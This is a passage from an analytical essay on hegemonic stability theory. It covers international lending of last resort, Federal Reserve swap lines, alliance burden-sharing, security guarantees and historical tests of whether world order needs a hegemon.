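The British economist Ralph Hawtrey concluded from these events that credits to a central bank in difficulties should cover "the full amount needed. There should be no limit" (quoted in Carré and Le Maux, 2022, *Financial Instability and International-Lender-of-Last-Resort Theory*). Kindleberger later adopted this view. A limited loan can make a run worse, because depositors know the money will run out and want to withdraw theirs before it does. If they believe the money cannot run out, most have no reason to withdraw.

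The case that an unlimited lender would have saved the Credit-Anstalt is weaker. The bank's losses were far larger than it had first admitted, so it needed new equity and not just a short-term loan. A bigger loan to Austria in May might still have protected the schilling, and perhaps Germany, while the government wound the bank down or rebuilt it. That seems to be the most that can be concluded from Kindleberger's argument about the Austrian stage of the crisis.

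### The monetarist explanation

Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz gave the main rival account of the Depression in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963). The American money stock fell by about a third between 1929 and 1933. Each wave of bank failures destroyed deposits and frightened people into holding cash, which forced the surviving banks to call in loans. With less money, people spent less, and prices and output fell. Friedman and Schwartz argued that the Federal Reserve could have stopped this by buying government bonds with newly created money. If they were right, the worst of the Depression was the mistake of one national central bank, and a competent Federal Reserve would have helped the world more than a leader would have.

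Kindleberger replied that the timing was wrong. Commodity prices plunged and car production collapsed soon after the crash, a year before the banking crisis of late 1930. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had cut its discount rate from 6 per cent to 2.5 per cent by June 1930. He concluded that credit had become cheap again but confidence had not returned. A monetarist can answer that borrowing at a low interest rate is still expensive when prices are falling. If a farmer borrows $100 for a year at 2.5 per cent and the price of grain falls by a tenth, he has to sell nearly 14 per cent more grain to repay the loan than $100 would have bought when he borrowed it.

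The two sides also disagreed about where panics come from. Kindleberger thought that debt and speculation built up over a long period until some trivial incident could start a run, so central banks would face panics even if they made no mistakes. In 1982 Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, sent him a draft paper on how bank failures had deepened the Depression. Kindleberger replied that only "the scholastic precincts of the Chicago school" needed proof that financial crises harm production.

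Friedman and Schwartz are probably right that the Federal Reserve could have done much more for the American economy after 1930. Their account explains less well why banks in Vienna and Berlin collapsed. The Federal Reserve's rate increase of October 1931 fits both accounts, since monetarists count it among the Federal Reserve's worst errors and Kindleberger could treat it as a consequence of Britain leaving the gold standard.

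The gold standard is a harder problem for Kindleberger than the monetarists are. Economic historians later found that countries that left gold early tended to recover sooner. Hawtrey had pointed out that a central bank on gold risked losing its reserves to withdrawals if it lent freely to its own banks. So in 1931 two items on Kindleberger's list, stable exchange rates and generous crisis lending, were partly in conflict. A stabilizer that had rescued every currency at its old gold value might have prolonged the downward pressure on prices.

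### Dollar swap lines

The Federal Reserve is the nearest thing to an international lender of last resort today, because it lends dollars to other central banks through swap lines. In the 2000s, European banks borrowed dollars for short terms and invested them in long-term American assets. When lenders stopped renewing those loans in 2007, the banks needed dollars that their own central banks could not create.

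The Council on Foreign Relations' *Central Bank Currency Swaps Tracker* explains the procedure, which has three steps. Suppose a euro costs $1.25:

1. The European Central Bank (ECB) gives the Federal Reserve €8 billion and receives $10 billion.
2. The ECB lends the dollars to banks in the euro area, on its own terms and at its own risk.
3. On an agreed date the ECB returns the $10 billion with interest and gets its €8 billion back, whatever has happened to the exchange rate since.

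If a French bank fails to repay, the ECB takes the loss. The Federal Reserve would lose money only if the ECB itself failed to repay and the euros were then worth less than the dollars the Fed had lent.

The Federal Reserve first used swap lines in the 1960s, mainly to defend exchange rates. It revived them in December 2007 for the ECB and the Swiss National Bank. In October 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, it removed the limit on how much the main central banks could draw. Carré and Le Maux point out that Kindleberger had recommended much the same policy thirty years earlier, with the Federal Reserve lending to other central banks quickly, without limit and without a penalty rate. Drawings peaked in December 2008 at more than $580 billion, about a quarter of the Federal Reserve's assets, according to Brookings' *What are Federal Reserve swap lines?* In the pandemic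 they peaked at about $449 billion, in late May 2020.

Carré and Le Maux note that the ECB paid more than the market rate for dollars from the swap lines in 2007–09, and that the Federal Reserve made substantial profits. They therefore reject the idea that the United States carried an undue share of the burden. In their reading, Kindleberger argued that a leader is needed both to pay for public goods and to issue the money that everyone needs in a panic, and later writers treated these two arguments as one. The swap lines support only the second argument. The United States supplied the dollars because nobody else could. It also acted in its own interest, since desperate foreign banks would otherwise have dumped American assets.

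Swap lines aren't a public good in the strict sense either, because the Federal Reserve chooses who gets one. In 2008 fourteen central banks had lines. A subcommittee could approve lines for the Group of Ten, the main financial centres, but the full policy committee had to vote on any other country. It approved Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore. Iceland, whose banks had grown to roughly ten times the size of its economy, asked for a line and did not get one. In 2020 the same fourteen central banks had lines, while China, India and Turkey did not. The Federal Reserve offered other central banks dollar loans against American government bonds, but only those that already owned such bonds could borrow this way.

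Poor countries with heavy debts are the hardest case. Kindleberger thought swaps unsuitable for them, because the lender would be left holding pesos or cruzeiros if they could not repay. When Mexico ran out of dollars in August 1982, the Federal Reserve made it a short-term loan of $1 billion and the American government bought $1 billion of its oil. Kindleberger found such improvisation "less than reassuring".

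### Why a rule cannot replace judgement

A lender of last resort is supposed to help borrowers who are sound but short of cash, and to let the others fail. In a panic the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose a bank owes 100 and holds assets that would sell for 105 in normal times but only 90 today, because everyone else is selling too. The bank is insolvent at today's prices but sound at normal ones. Whether prices recover depends partly on whether the lender steps in. The lender therefore has to estimate what the assets would be worth if it did, which the bank's balance sheet doesn't show.

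The lender cannot reliably avoid the judgement by listing in advance what collateral it will accept, because such lists go out of date. In the crisis of 1825 the Bank of England had to lend against assets that it did not usually take. In 1974 the Federal Reserve had to protect deposits that an American bank had taken through its London branch, a kind of business that had hardly existed twenty years before. The economist Hyman Minsky, whose work on financial instability influenced Kindleberger, had expected this. He wrote in 1957 that "the next financial crisis will never be just like the last one" because banks keep inventing new ways to borrow.

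If banks were guaranteed a rescue and knew exactly which assets would qualify, they would also take more risks with those assets, a problem known as moral hazard. Some economists therefore want central banks to stay vague about whom they would save. Carré and Le Maux object that vagueness adds to the fear the lender is trying to calm.

Rules can still do a good deal. Deposit insurance pays small savers automatically, and a standing swap line fixes the terms of a loan before anyone needs it. Swap lines also divide up the decisions, since the Federal Reserve decides only which central banks to trust, and each of them decides which of its own banks deserve help. But somebody still has to make both decisions. Kindleberger's rule of lending quickly and without limit specifies how to lend but not to whom. He accepted that all rescues are "inherently political", because someone has to choose who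 survives.

### Can foreign central banks still rely on the dollar?

A government that is free to judge who is sound can also reward its friends. In October 2025 the US Treasury announced a $20 billion swap arrangement for Argentina, whose president, Javier Milei, was a political ally of Trump's and faced a currency crisis and an election. The money came from a Treasury fund that presidents have long used for foreign policy, not from the Federal Reserve. In May 2026 the United Arab Emirates said that it was also discussing a swap line, which its officials wanted from the Federal Reserve. Its trade minister said, "It is not about bailing out" (Bove 2026, *Dollar swaps were once emergency lifelines for foreign powers*).

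In *Taking geopolitically motivated US swap lines too far would harm the dollar*, Mazarei and Obstfeld (2026) accept that the Treasury may sometimes lend for geopolitical reasons, but want the Federal Reserve to lend mainly to protect global stability. They write that laws and norms have partly restrained political abuse so far, but that nobody can now take this restraint for granted. If governments came to think that emergency dollars depended on political favour, they would try to hold and owe fewer dollars. The economist Kenneth Rogoff told Reuters that he would not be surprised if the administration used swap lines as leverage.

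In August 2026 there was a dispute over whether the Federal Reserve should raise its limit of $60 billion per borrower on loans against government bonds. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for the increase, and Japan planned to use such loans to support the yen. Money, Banking and Financial Markets' *The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (2026) opposes the increase because it would let a foreign government's exchange-rate target affect the size of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet. By contrast, The Wall Street Journal's *This Economic Weapon Is Worth Congress's Attention* (2026) praises swap lines as a foreign-policy tool that costs almost nothing and earns interest, and urges Congress to loosen the limits on them.

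These cases are evidence of political pressure, but none of them involved refusing dollars to the central banks of Canada, Japan, Britain, Switzerland or the euro area, with which the Federal Reserve still has standing lines. It is uncertain whether the Fed would lend in the next panic, when a foreign central bank would have no time to find another lender.

The alternatives are still modest. The ECB is reviewing its own swap lines (Koroes, *ECB to review swap line framework over coming months*, 2026). China's central bank has about three times as many lines as the ECB, according to Central Banking's *Swap lines with PBoC outnumber those with ECB by factor of three* (2026). But the Council on Foreign Relations finds that thirteen of the seventeen countries that have drawn on the Chinese lines did so to bolster their reserves. A European bank that owes dollars cannot repay them in renminbi,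 and only the Federal Reserve can create dollars without limit.

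## What does a hegemon do for security and the enforcement of rules?

All five of Kindleberger's functions are economic. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, gave a broader list in his speech to the World Economic Forum in January 2026, published as *Davos 2026*. He said American hegemony had helped to provide open sea lanes, a stable financial system, collective security and support for ways of resolving disputes. Only the financial system is on Kindleberger's list. The other three depend largely on armed force, or on everyone knowing that somebody has it.

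### Order without a government

Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, asked how anyone can govern a system that has no government. He paired the things that keep order within a country with their nearest equivalents among states:

| Within a country | Among states |
|---|---|
| Government | Dominance of the great powers |
| Authority | Hierarchy of prestige |
| Property rights | Division of territory |
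| Law | Rules of the system |

He used "governing" to mean influence, not full control, which no state has ever had over an international system. He argued that governing depends on the distribution of power, the hierarchy of prestige and the rules.

The distribution of power determines which states can govern. One state may dominate the others, two may each control a sphere, or several may keep one another in check through alliances and wars. Gilpin thought domination by one state was the most common pattern until modern times.

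*Prestige* here means a "reputation for power", especially military power. It covers what other governments believe a state can do and whether they believe it is willing to do it. On the lane, the neighbours move their cars as soon as they hear the tractor start, because they remember the one it towed away. A state with enough prestige gets its way without fighting and usually without making a threat.

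Gilpin took much of this from Ralph Hawtrey, the same economist who wanted unlimited lending to central banks in 1931. Hawtrey reasoned that if two countries know which of them would win a war, the weaker one will give way and there is no need to fight it. But nobody can measure strength exactly, since it depends partly on the quality of the troops, the competence of the leaders and luck. Governments therefore look for clues. If a country backs down, others suspect a hidden weakness and push harder next time. This helps to explain why a hegemon may fight over a place that matters little to it. (Reputations also lag behind real strength, which is important in Gilpin's account of how hegemonic orders end.)

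The rules cover diplomacy, the conduct of war, and trade. Some are customs and others are treaties, and the most important treaties have followed great wars. The Peace of Westphalia in 1648 was the first to bring together all the major powers of an international system. Gilpin treated it and the settlements of 1713, 1815 and 1919 as constitutions for Europe. States follow rules partly because they share an interest in them, but he thought the rules mainly reflect what the strongest states want.

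Gilpin gives three reasons why other states might accept a dominant power's right to rule: it won the last great war, it supplies public goods, and it may share their religion or ideology. He adds that the last two usually count for little. This is surprising from a founder of hegemonic stability theory, because it implies that other states' memory of the dominant power's victory does more to sustain the order than their gratitude for public goods such as open sea lanes.

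### How a guarantee works

A security guarantee is a promise to defend another state if it is attacked. The United States has made such promises to Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO, among others. A guarantee can deter a calculating enemy even if the guarantor would probably break it. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 by seizing an ally's province if the guarantor stayed out, and would lose 40 if the guarantor fought. The attack is worth trying only if the guarantor is less than 20 per cent likely to fight.

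Reassuring an ally takes a more credible promise than deterring an enemy. A government whose country might be destroyed will not disband half its army on a 25 per cent chance of help. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, reckoned that American retaliation needed only 5 per cent credibility to deter the Russians but 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. President de Gaulle doubted that the Americans would risk New York to save Paris, and France built its own nuclear weapons.

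A hegemon can make a guarantee more believable by stationing troops in the ally's country. If the United States does this, an invasion would kill American soldiers on the first day, and the president would find it hard to stay out of the war. In *David's Friend Goliath* (2006), Michael Mandelbaum, a scholar of American foreign policy, counted about 185,000 American military personnel in Europe and East Asia.

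Mandelbaum's main point is that these troops also reassure the ally's neighbours. Without an American guarantee, Japan might arm out of fear of China, and South Korea might then arm out of fear of Japan, even if none of them wanted a war. With the guarantee, Japan has less need to arm, so its neighbours have less to fear. Mandelbaum says American forces in Europe reassured the western countries about Russia, and Russia about Germany.

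The National Interest's *Beyond American Hegemony* describes the same policy less kindly, as "dual containment" of both America's enemies and its allies. In this reading, Washington wanted German and Japanese industry on its side in the Cold War but did not want either country to become an independent military power again. The two descriptions are compatible, because an American garrison can protect Japan and also limit what Japan does. Japan's neighbours probably valued both.

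### Who pays for the alliance

An ally that believes the guarantee has less reason to spend on its own defence. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, explained this with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose a warship costs 1. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy ten, because the tenth is worth slightly more than 1 to it and an eleventh would be worth only 0.9. Little Atlantis alone would buy three. If they form an alliance against a common enemy, every ship protects both. Big Atlantis still buys ten, and Little Atlantis buys none, because an eleventh ship would be worth only 0.4 to it.

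The larger ally therefore pays more than its share of the benefit would justify. The alliance also ends up with too few ships. The eleventh ship would cost 1 and be worth 1.3 to the two countries together, but neither will buy it. Each ally stops buying when the next ship would be worth less to that ally than it costs, although the alliance would gain by continuing until the next ship was worth less to all the members combined than it costs.

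In practice, allies rarely cut their defence spending to nothing. Free protection is like extra income, and a country may spend some of it on more defence. In an all-out war, it may spend all of it on defence. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even though American mobilization was adding to the forces on its side.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on the fourteen NATO members for which they had 1964 figures. The United States spent 9 per cent of its national product on defence, Britain 7 per cent, Belgium 3.7 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. They ranked the members by size of economy and by the share spent on defence, and found a correlation of 0.49 between the rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. With so few countries, that is only moderate evidence, though it passed the usual test of statistical significance. Portugal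 fitted the pattern worst. It had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 per cent, partly because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Without Portugal, the correlation would be about 0.73. The United States had 60 per cent of the alliance's income and paid 71 per cent of its defence spending, although some of that money went on forces in Asia.

Economists who repeated Olson and Zeckhauser's test found little sign that larger allies carried a disproportionate share of the defense burden after 1967, when NATO adopted a strategy that relied more on conventional forces. Nuclear missiles that deter an attack on Germany also deter one on Belgium, but a tank division on the German border protects Germany more than Portugal, so Germany has a reason to pay for it. Olson and Zeckhauser had already recognized that forces serving a purely national purpose are less open to free riding,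 which led them to the odd conclusion that allies who distrust one another may keep larger armies.

A hegemon that reassures its allies about one another removes one of their reasons to arm. Americans complained that the Europeans spent too little on defence, but the low spending was partly a result of successful American policy.

Washington could do little about it. As with the patrol fleet, a threat to stop paying was not credible, because the Soviet Union might have won before Belgium started contributing more. Expelling a member would have weakened the alliance and perhaps given the Soviet Union a new ally. Small members knew this, which gave them the better bargaining position.

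The theory also predicts that allies will arm if they stop believing the guarantee. Carney said at Davos that Canadians could no longer assume that geography and alliances would keep them safe, and that Canada would double its defence spending by the end of the decade. An American president can get allies to spend more by making them doubt the guarantee, but enemies may come to doubt it too.

### Sea lanes and nuclear weapons

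Mandelbaum credits the US Navy with keeping the shipping lanes of the Atlantic and Pacific safe, and in a talk summarized in the Middle East Forum's *The Case for America as "Goliath"* he adds the Persian Gulf and its oil. The British navy did much the same in the nineteenth century, when it also hunted slave ships. People notice this protection mainly when it fails, as it did in the Red Sea from November 2023, when the Houthi movement in Yemen attacked merchant ships with missiles and drones. American and British air strikes did not stop the attacks, and many shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa instead. A stronger navy can deter a weaker one, but a militia with cheap missiles can frighten insurers by hitting just an occasional ship.

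A hegemon can slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making them less attractive or harder to get. Its security guarantees make them less attractive. The Washington Examiner's *Power for Good*, a review of Mandelbaum's book on the subject, repeats his claim that the United States has "reduced the demand for nuclear weapons" to well below what it would have been. As examples of making the weapons harder to get, Mandelbaum cites the large part of American intelligence work that monitors nuclear activity abroad and the programme that secured weapons and materials in the former Soviet Union.

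The American security guarantee gave South Korea a reason not to want a nuclear bomb, and the United States could also threaten to withdraw it. After the United States removed one of its two army divisions from South Korea in 1971, the South Korean government secretly began work on a bomb. The United States pressed France to cancel the sale of a plant that could have produced plutonium, and warned South Korea that the whole alliance was at risk. South Korea gave up the plan.

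It is hard to say how much of the world's nuclear restraint is due to the United States. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Today nine have them. But nuclear weapons are expensive, most governments have signed a treaty not to build them, and some never wanted them. Non-proliferation is also close to a weakest-link good, since a single government willing to sell its designs can undo much of what the others have done. A security guarantee doesn't help with a country like North Korea, which wants nuclear weapons mainly as protection against the hegemon.

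### Who detects, who judges and who punishes

To enforce a rule, somebody has to notice a possible breach, decide whether it broke the rule, and punish the offender. Within a country, police, courts and prisons divide this work. Among states, a hegemon may do all of it, and the results depend a good deal on whether anyone else takes part.

The two US-led wars against Iraq show how enforcement works when a breach is obvious and when it is disputed. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United Nations Security Council condemned the invasion and later authorized force, and a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out. In 2003 the United States accused Iraq of hiding forbidden weapons. UN inspectors wanted more time, and the Council did not authorize an attack. The United States judged the matter itself, using its own intelligence, and invaded with Britain and a few other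 allies. It found no stockpiles. An independent judge might have made the same mistake, but it would have had less at stake in the decision.

Trade disputes have the opposite problem, because the judge is independent but has little power to punish. Antigua and Barbuda won a case at the World Trade Organization in 2005 against American restrictions on online gambling. The WTO leaves punishment to the winning country, and its arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, too little to matter to an economy the size of America's. The United States left the restrictions in place. It later blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

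A hegemon that judges its own case can enforce rules unevenly even without bad motives. Suppose it gains 8 from upholding a rule and loses 5 by punishing a breach. It will punish an ordinary offender. If the offender also hosts a naval base worth 10 to the hegemon and would close it in retaliation, the hegemon would lose 15 by punishing it, so it does not. If the hegemon breaks the rule itself, no other state is strong enough to punish it without suffering unacceptable losses. The United States has long tolerated Israel's nuclear weapons, and in 2008 it obtained an exemption for India from nuclear trade rules, while it treated the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Iran as grounds for sanctions or war.

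Carney admitted at Davos that governments like Canada's had always known the strongest states exempted themselves from the rules when it suited them. They also knew that how strictly international law was applied depended on "the identity of the accused or the victim". Canada had kept quiet, he said, because the arrangement was useful. He compared Canada to a greengrocer in an essay by the Czech dissident Václav Havel. The greengrocer puts a communist slogan in his shop window every morning to avoid trouble.

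The admission is more credible than the same accusation from Moscow or Beijing would be, since Canada gained as much from the American order as almost anyone. It also suggests that uneven enforcement alone did not make the order collapse. Carney says the order broke because great powers had begun to use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons, so countries like Canada no longer got enough in return for their silence.

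### Government or protection racket?

Mandelbaum calls the United States the world's government. He rejects the word "empire" because the United States does not aim to rule other societies, and he thinks it supplies them with many of the services that governments supply at home. His main evidence is that by 2006 no coalition had formed against the United States, despite all the complaints about it, whereas other countries had formed coalitions against Napoleon, Germany and the Soviet Union. Foreigners cannot vote in American elections, but he notes that they can lobby in Washington. Even Sudan, whose government the United States had accused of genocide, signed a $530,000 contract with a Washington lobbyist.

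Another review of the book, Publishers Weekly's *The Case for Goliath*, points out that this government cannot tax anyone or pass laws, that other countries have their own armies, and that nobody has expressly agreed to its rule. The American Interest (2006) adds that Mandelbaum was describing only services that the United States provides, not a contract.

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the historical sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) compared the early states of Europe to protection rackets. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a danger and then charges for protection against it, whereas a legitimate protector guards against a danger it does not control, especially if it charges no more than its competitors. Kings often started the wars from which they protected their subjects, so many governments were racketeers by this standard.

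Tilly borrowed from the economic historian Frederic Lane a way to measure the overcharge. If a prince can hold off his enemies and keep order for 50 million pounds but collects 75 million in taxes for the purpose, the extra 25 million is *tribute*. The subjects may still be better off than they would be without him. A merchant who pays 10 pounds for protection that costs his foreign rivals 15 gains 5 pounds by living under an efficient prince.

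By these tests, the United States of the Cold War looks more like a protector than a racketeer. It did not create the Soviet threat to its allies. Judging by Olson and Zeckhauser's figures, it undercharged its larger European allies in money, although they also gave it military bases and political support in return. Allies could also leave, as France showed in 1966 when it withdrew from NATO's military command and told American troops to go, and the troops left. By contrast, when Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Soviet alliance, Soviet tanks crushed its government within days.

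Mandelbaum's own evidence, the absence of a coalition against the hegemon, is weaker because victims of a protection racket do not usually form coalitions either. Tilly observed that other power holders tend to back whoever controls the most force, partly from fear and partly because they want a stable environment. One would therefore expect no resistance whether the protector was good or frightening.

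The comparison with a racket became harder to dismiss in January 2026, when the United States was threatening tariffs on European allies that opposed its attempt to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member. Carney opposed the tariffs in his speech. A protector that demands concessions from its allies in return for not harming them meets Tilly's definition of a racketeer, even if it still protects them from everyone else.

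Tilly's history also offers some hope, because rulers who wanted taxes and soldiers needed their subjects' cooperation. Where people resisted hard enough, rulers conceded rights, courts and representative assemblies, which then limited what later rulers could do.

### Why a hegemon might bind itself

The Princeton political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues in *Liberal Leviathan* (2011) that a sensible hegemon makes such concessions without waiting for a revolt. He asks why the United States put so much effort after 1945 into institutions that limited its own freedom, when it could have dominated other countries case by case.

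Ikenberry argues that a hegemon can win most disputes with weaker states, but each one takes time and resources. If the other states accept a set of rules, the hegemon doesn't have to keep coercing them. They are more likely to accept the rules, and to see them as legitimate, if the hegemon has agreed to follow them too. Institutions may also outlast the power that created them, so a hegemon that expects to decline can protect its interests by building them while it is strong. He compares this to ruling parties that expect to lose an election and strengthen the courts before leaving office.

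Ikenberry thinks weaker states often accept a deal with the hegemon early, even though they might get a better one by waiting until it has declined, because they gain some protection against arbitrary treatment and a say in decisions at once. The hegemon gives up some of what it could have taken immediately, and in exchange the weaker states commit themselves for the long term.

Ikenberry doesn't expect the hegemon to be generous in this bargain. Every state would like rules that restrict other states more than itself, and a hegemon is in the best position to get them. For example, the most important decisions at the International Monetary Fund need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States can block them alone because it has about a sixth. The uneven enforcement that Carney described is therefore part of the bargain as Ikenberry understands it, as long as the exemptions stay few enough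 for other states to keep accepting it.

Gilpin and Ikenberry disagree about how much this consent matters. Gilpin thinks the order rests mainly on military power and that consent adds little. Ikenberry thinks that once states regard an order as legitimate, they obey its rules partly because they believe they should, without calculating each time whether obeying is in their interest.

The weak point in Ikenberry's argument is that nobody can force the strongest state to keep its promises. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, a review of Ikenberry's earlier book *After Victory*, Schweller (2001) praised the book but doubted that institutions such as NATO and the WTO really limit a hegemon's power. The strong version of Ikenberry's claim was that the United States had tied itself to other countries too closely to break free, and he admits that the George W. Bush administration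 then tried to do so. His weaker version was that a president would not want to break free, and would be punished for trying. He thinks that Bush "may well have paid a price", and notes that the administration retreated from its policies in its last years.

The main way other states can punish the United States is to take their business elsewhere. Carney said that Canada had signed twelve trade and security deals on four continents in six months, as well as a defence procurement arrangement with the European Union and new partnerships with China and Qatar. Shifting trade this way takes years to have much effect on the United States, and it also hurts Canada, which has to replace a large market next door with smaller or more distant ones.

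## Does the historical record show that order needs a hegemon?

Britain and the United States did much of what the theory expects of a hegemon, but that doesn't show that order depended on them. The theory could be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- A hegemon is **necessary** for order. One open and orderly period without a hegemon would refute this.
- A hegemon is **sufficient** for order. One hegemon that presided over closed markets or disorder would refute this.
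- A hegemon makes order **more likely**. No single period can refute this, so a test has to compare many.

Kindleberger thought a single stabilizer was necessary. Gilpin denied that hegemony was sufficient, and Krasner claimed only that trade is most likely to be open while a hegemon is rising.

The claim that a hegemon is sufficient for order can also become circular. If a hegemon is by definition willing to uphold the rules, and scholars judge its willingness by whether it upheld them, then a state that didn't uphold them can't count as a hegemon. A fair test has to measure a state's power separately from how the state used it.

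### Krasner's six periods

Krasner did measure openness and power separately. He judged openness by tariffs, by the ratio of trade to national income, and by how much large states traded within their own regional blocs. He judged power by comparing the leading country with its nearest rival on income per head, size of economy, and shares of world trade and foreign investment.

| Period | Trade | Leading power | Fits the theory? |
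|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Opening | Britain, rising | Yes |
| 1879–1900 | Closing somewhat | Britain, starting to decline | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Opening | Britain, declining further | No |
| 1919–1939 | Closing | United States, now the strongest economy | No |
| 1945–1960 | Opening | United States, dominant | Yes |
| 1960–1976 | Still fairly open | United States, declining | No |

Coin tosses would also get three of the six right on average, but three of the verdicts are open to dispute.

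Whether Britain declined between 1879 and 1900 depends on the measure. In Krasner's own figures, British income per head fell from 1.3 times the American level to about equal to it. But Britain's share of world trade stayed at about 2.2 times that of its nearest rival, and its lead in foreign investment grew slightly. Trade became less open during this period even though, by those two measures, the hegemon had not declined.

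The interwar period might fit after all. In 1928 the American economy was more than three times as large as the next largest, but the American share of world trade was only 26 per cent larger than Britain's. Krasner was unsure whether that was enough to open the trading system. If it was not, there was no hegemon, and the theory correctly predicts a closed one. The period after 1960 would also fit if *A Really Big Question* is right that American decline was largely an illusion. Depending on these three judgements, the theory fits between two and five periods.

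Krasner himself concluded that the pattern is "out of phase", because policy responds to changes in power after a long delay. Free trade strengthened British exporters and the City of London and weakened the farmers who would have opposed it, so Britain kept its market open after its power had declined. In the United States, congressional committees set tariffs until 1934 and tended to settle disputes between industries by protecting all of them. Governments changed course only after a shock such as the Irish potato famine, the Depression or a world war.

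This is historically plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If policy can lag power by up to several decades, a closed market under a strong state and an open one under a weak state can both be explained as delays.

### Did Britain open Europe's markets?

A correlation between British power and low tariffs would better support the theory if there were evidence that Britain used its power to lower tariffs. McKeown (1983), in *Hegemonic stability theory and 19th century tariff levels in Europe*, looked for such evidence and concluded that Britain's behaviour was generally inconsistent with the theory. In a standard history of British commercial policy, he found one clear case of Britain linking trade to security. In 1836 Britain warned Portugal that higher tariffs might make Britain "extremely indifferent" to Portuguese security, but Portugal raised its tariffs anyway.

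McKeown's alternative is a political business cycle. In a slump, firms and farmers who are losing money demand protection, and a government that wants to stay in office has reason to grant it. The pressure eases in a boom. This explains the German tariff of 1879 and the American tariff of 1930, which both came during a depression, without reference to a hegemon.

Lacher and Germann, in *Before Hegemony* (2012), go further and deny that Britain was a hegemon at all. From 1820 to 1913, Britain spent a smaller share of its income on its armed forces than any other great power. When it abolished its grain tariffs in 1846, it did not bargain for reciprocal cuts, and few European countries followed. The network of low-tariff treaties began with the Anglo-French treaty of 1860, and Lacher and Germann name France as its main architect. Britain did not try to stop other countries from raising tariffs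 again.

Krasner gives Britain more credit for the 1860 trade treaty with France. Napoleon III cared less about trade than about good relations with Britain, partly because of its military strength. Britain also supplied the money and short-term credit that much trade relied on. Outside Europe, it used force to open markets in India, Africa and Latin America.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. Britain could compel weak countries and could offer strong ones an example, a market and a currency. But it did not make other major powers keep their markets open, as the coercive version of the theory requires. If France organized Europe's most open decades, those decades are also a problem for the claim that a hegemon is necessary, unless lending and setting an example are enough to make a state a hegemon.

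Later researchers replaced the handful of periods with statistics taken every year or every five years. Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and International Trade*, used an index of how unevenly power is divided among the major states. He found a U-shaped relationship, with trade high relative to world output when power was very concentrated or widely spread, and lowest in between. One explanation is that mainly mid-sized states are tempted to impose an optimum tariff, since small states gain little from it and a dominant one may hold back for the reasons Gowa gave. If this is right, a hegemon's decline could first reduce trade and later increase it.

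Tariffs may also partly result from falling trade. *Tariffs and Trade Fluctuations* applied a Granger test, which asks whether past changes in one series help to predict later changes in another, to British, American, French, German and Japanese data from 1854 to 1990. The results were mixed, but changes in trade came before changes in tariffs more often than the reverse. This supports McKeown's business cycle explanation and weakens any argument that a hegemon leads to low tariffs, which then lead to more trade.

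### Three monetary systems

Money is a better subject for the theory than trade, because somebody has to design a monetary system's rules and issue its currency. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, compared the gold standard before 1914, the gold-exchange standard between the wars, and Bretton Woods. For each, he asked whether the leading country's market power explained how the system began, how it worked and why it ended.

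| | Creation | Operation | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gold standard** | Countries abandoned silver as its price fell | London led, but relied on other countries' cooperation | War, after strains had begun to appear |
| **Gold-exchange standard** | A weakened Britain shaped the plan | France and the United States absorbed gold | A run on the pound spread to the dollar |
| **Bretton Woods** | The United States led, with concessions to Britain | American aid at first, then joint rescues | Dollars held abroad outgrew American gold |

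British power explains little about why other countries adopted the gold standard. Britain had officially been on gold since 1821 and remained almost alone for half a century, including the decades when its industry was furthest ahead. Then new mines in Nevada and elsewhere greatly increased the world's supply of silver. The price of silver in London fell by 15 per cent between 1871 and 1881, and countries that still coined it faced inflation. Gold was the obvious alternative, and adopting it also made it easier to borrow in London.

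The interwar case is almost the reverse of what the theory predicts. The 1922 Genoa conference discussed how to rebuild the monetary system. The United States, by then a stronger economy than Britain, sent no official delegation, and Britain's proposals became the basis of the resolutions. Many countries adopted the main proposal, to let central banks hold foreign currency as well as gold in their reserves. Eichengreen concluded that planning and effort can to some extent substitute for economic power.

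Bretton Woods fits the theory best, but not completely. Keynes, negotiating for Britain, wanted a $26 billion fund, and the American plan offered $5 billion. They settled on $8.8 billion, so the Americans largely got their way on the fund's size. But Britain, bankrupted by the war and dependent on American loans, won the right to devalue its currency when in serious difficulty and to keep controls on capital.

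The interwar years provide the strongest evidence that the day-to-day running of the system needs a hegemon. Between 1928 and 1932 France increased its gold reserves from $1.2 billion to $3.3 billion, and by the end of 1932 France and the United States together held nearly 63 per cent of the gold in the world's central banks. Central banks kept raising interest rates to attract gold from one another. These increases cancelled each other out but still depressed their economies. No central bank between the wars was influential enough for the others to follow its lead, as they had followed the Bank of England's before 1914.

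Even before 1914, London could lead only because other central banks also put the gold value of their currencies ahead of employment at home. The arrangement served Europe better than Latin America, which lost capital when European interest rates rose. The Bank of England was also not the lender of last resort that the theory requires, since in the crises of 1890 and 1907 it was itself a candidate for emergency loans.

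The United States acted as a stabilizer just after 1945. It gave Europe $11.6 billion through the Marshall Plan and accepted European and Japanese exports while those countries discriminated against American goods. By the 1960s it could no longer stabilize the system alone. The main financial powers organized rescues jointly as the Group of Ten, and when speculators bought gold in 1967 and 1968, a pool of central banks sold $3 billion of it to maintain the official price. The United States supplied about $2.2 billion of that gold, and its partners supplied the rest.

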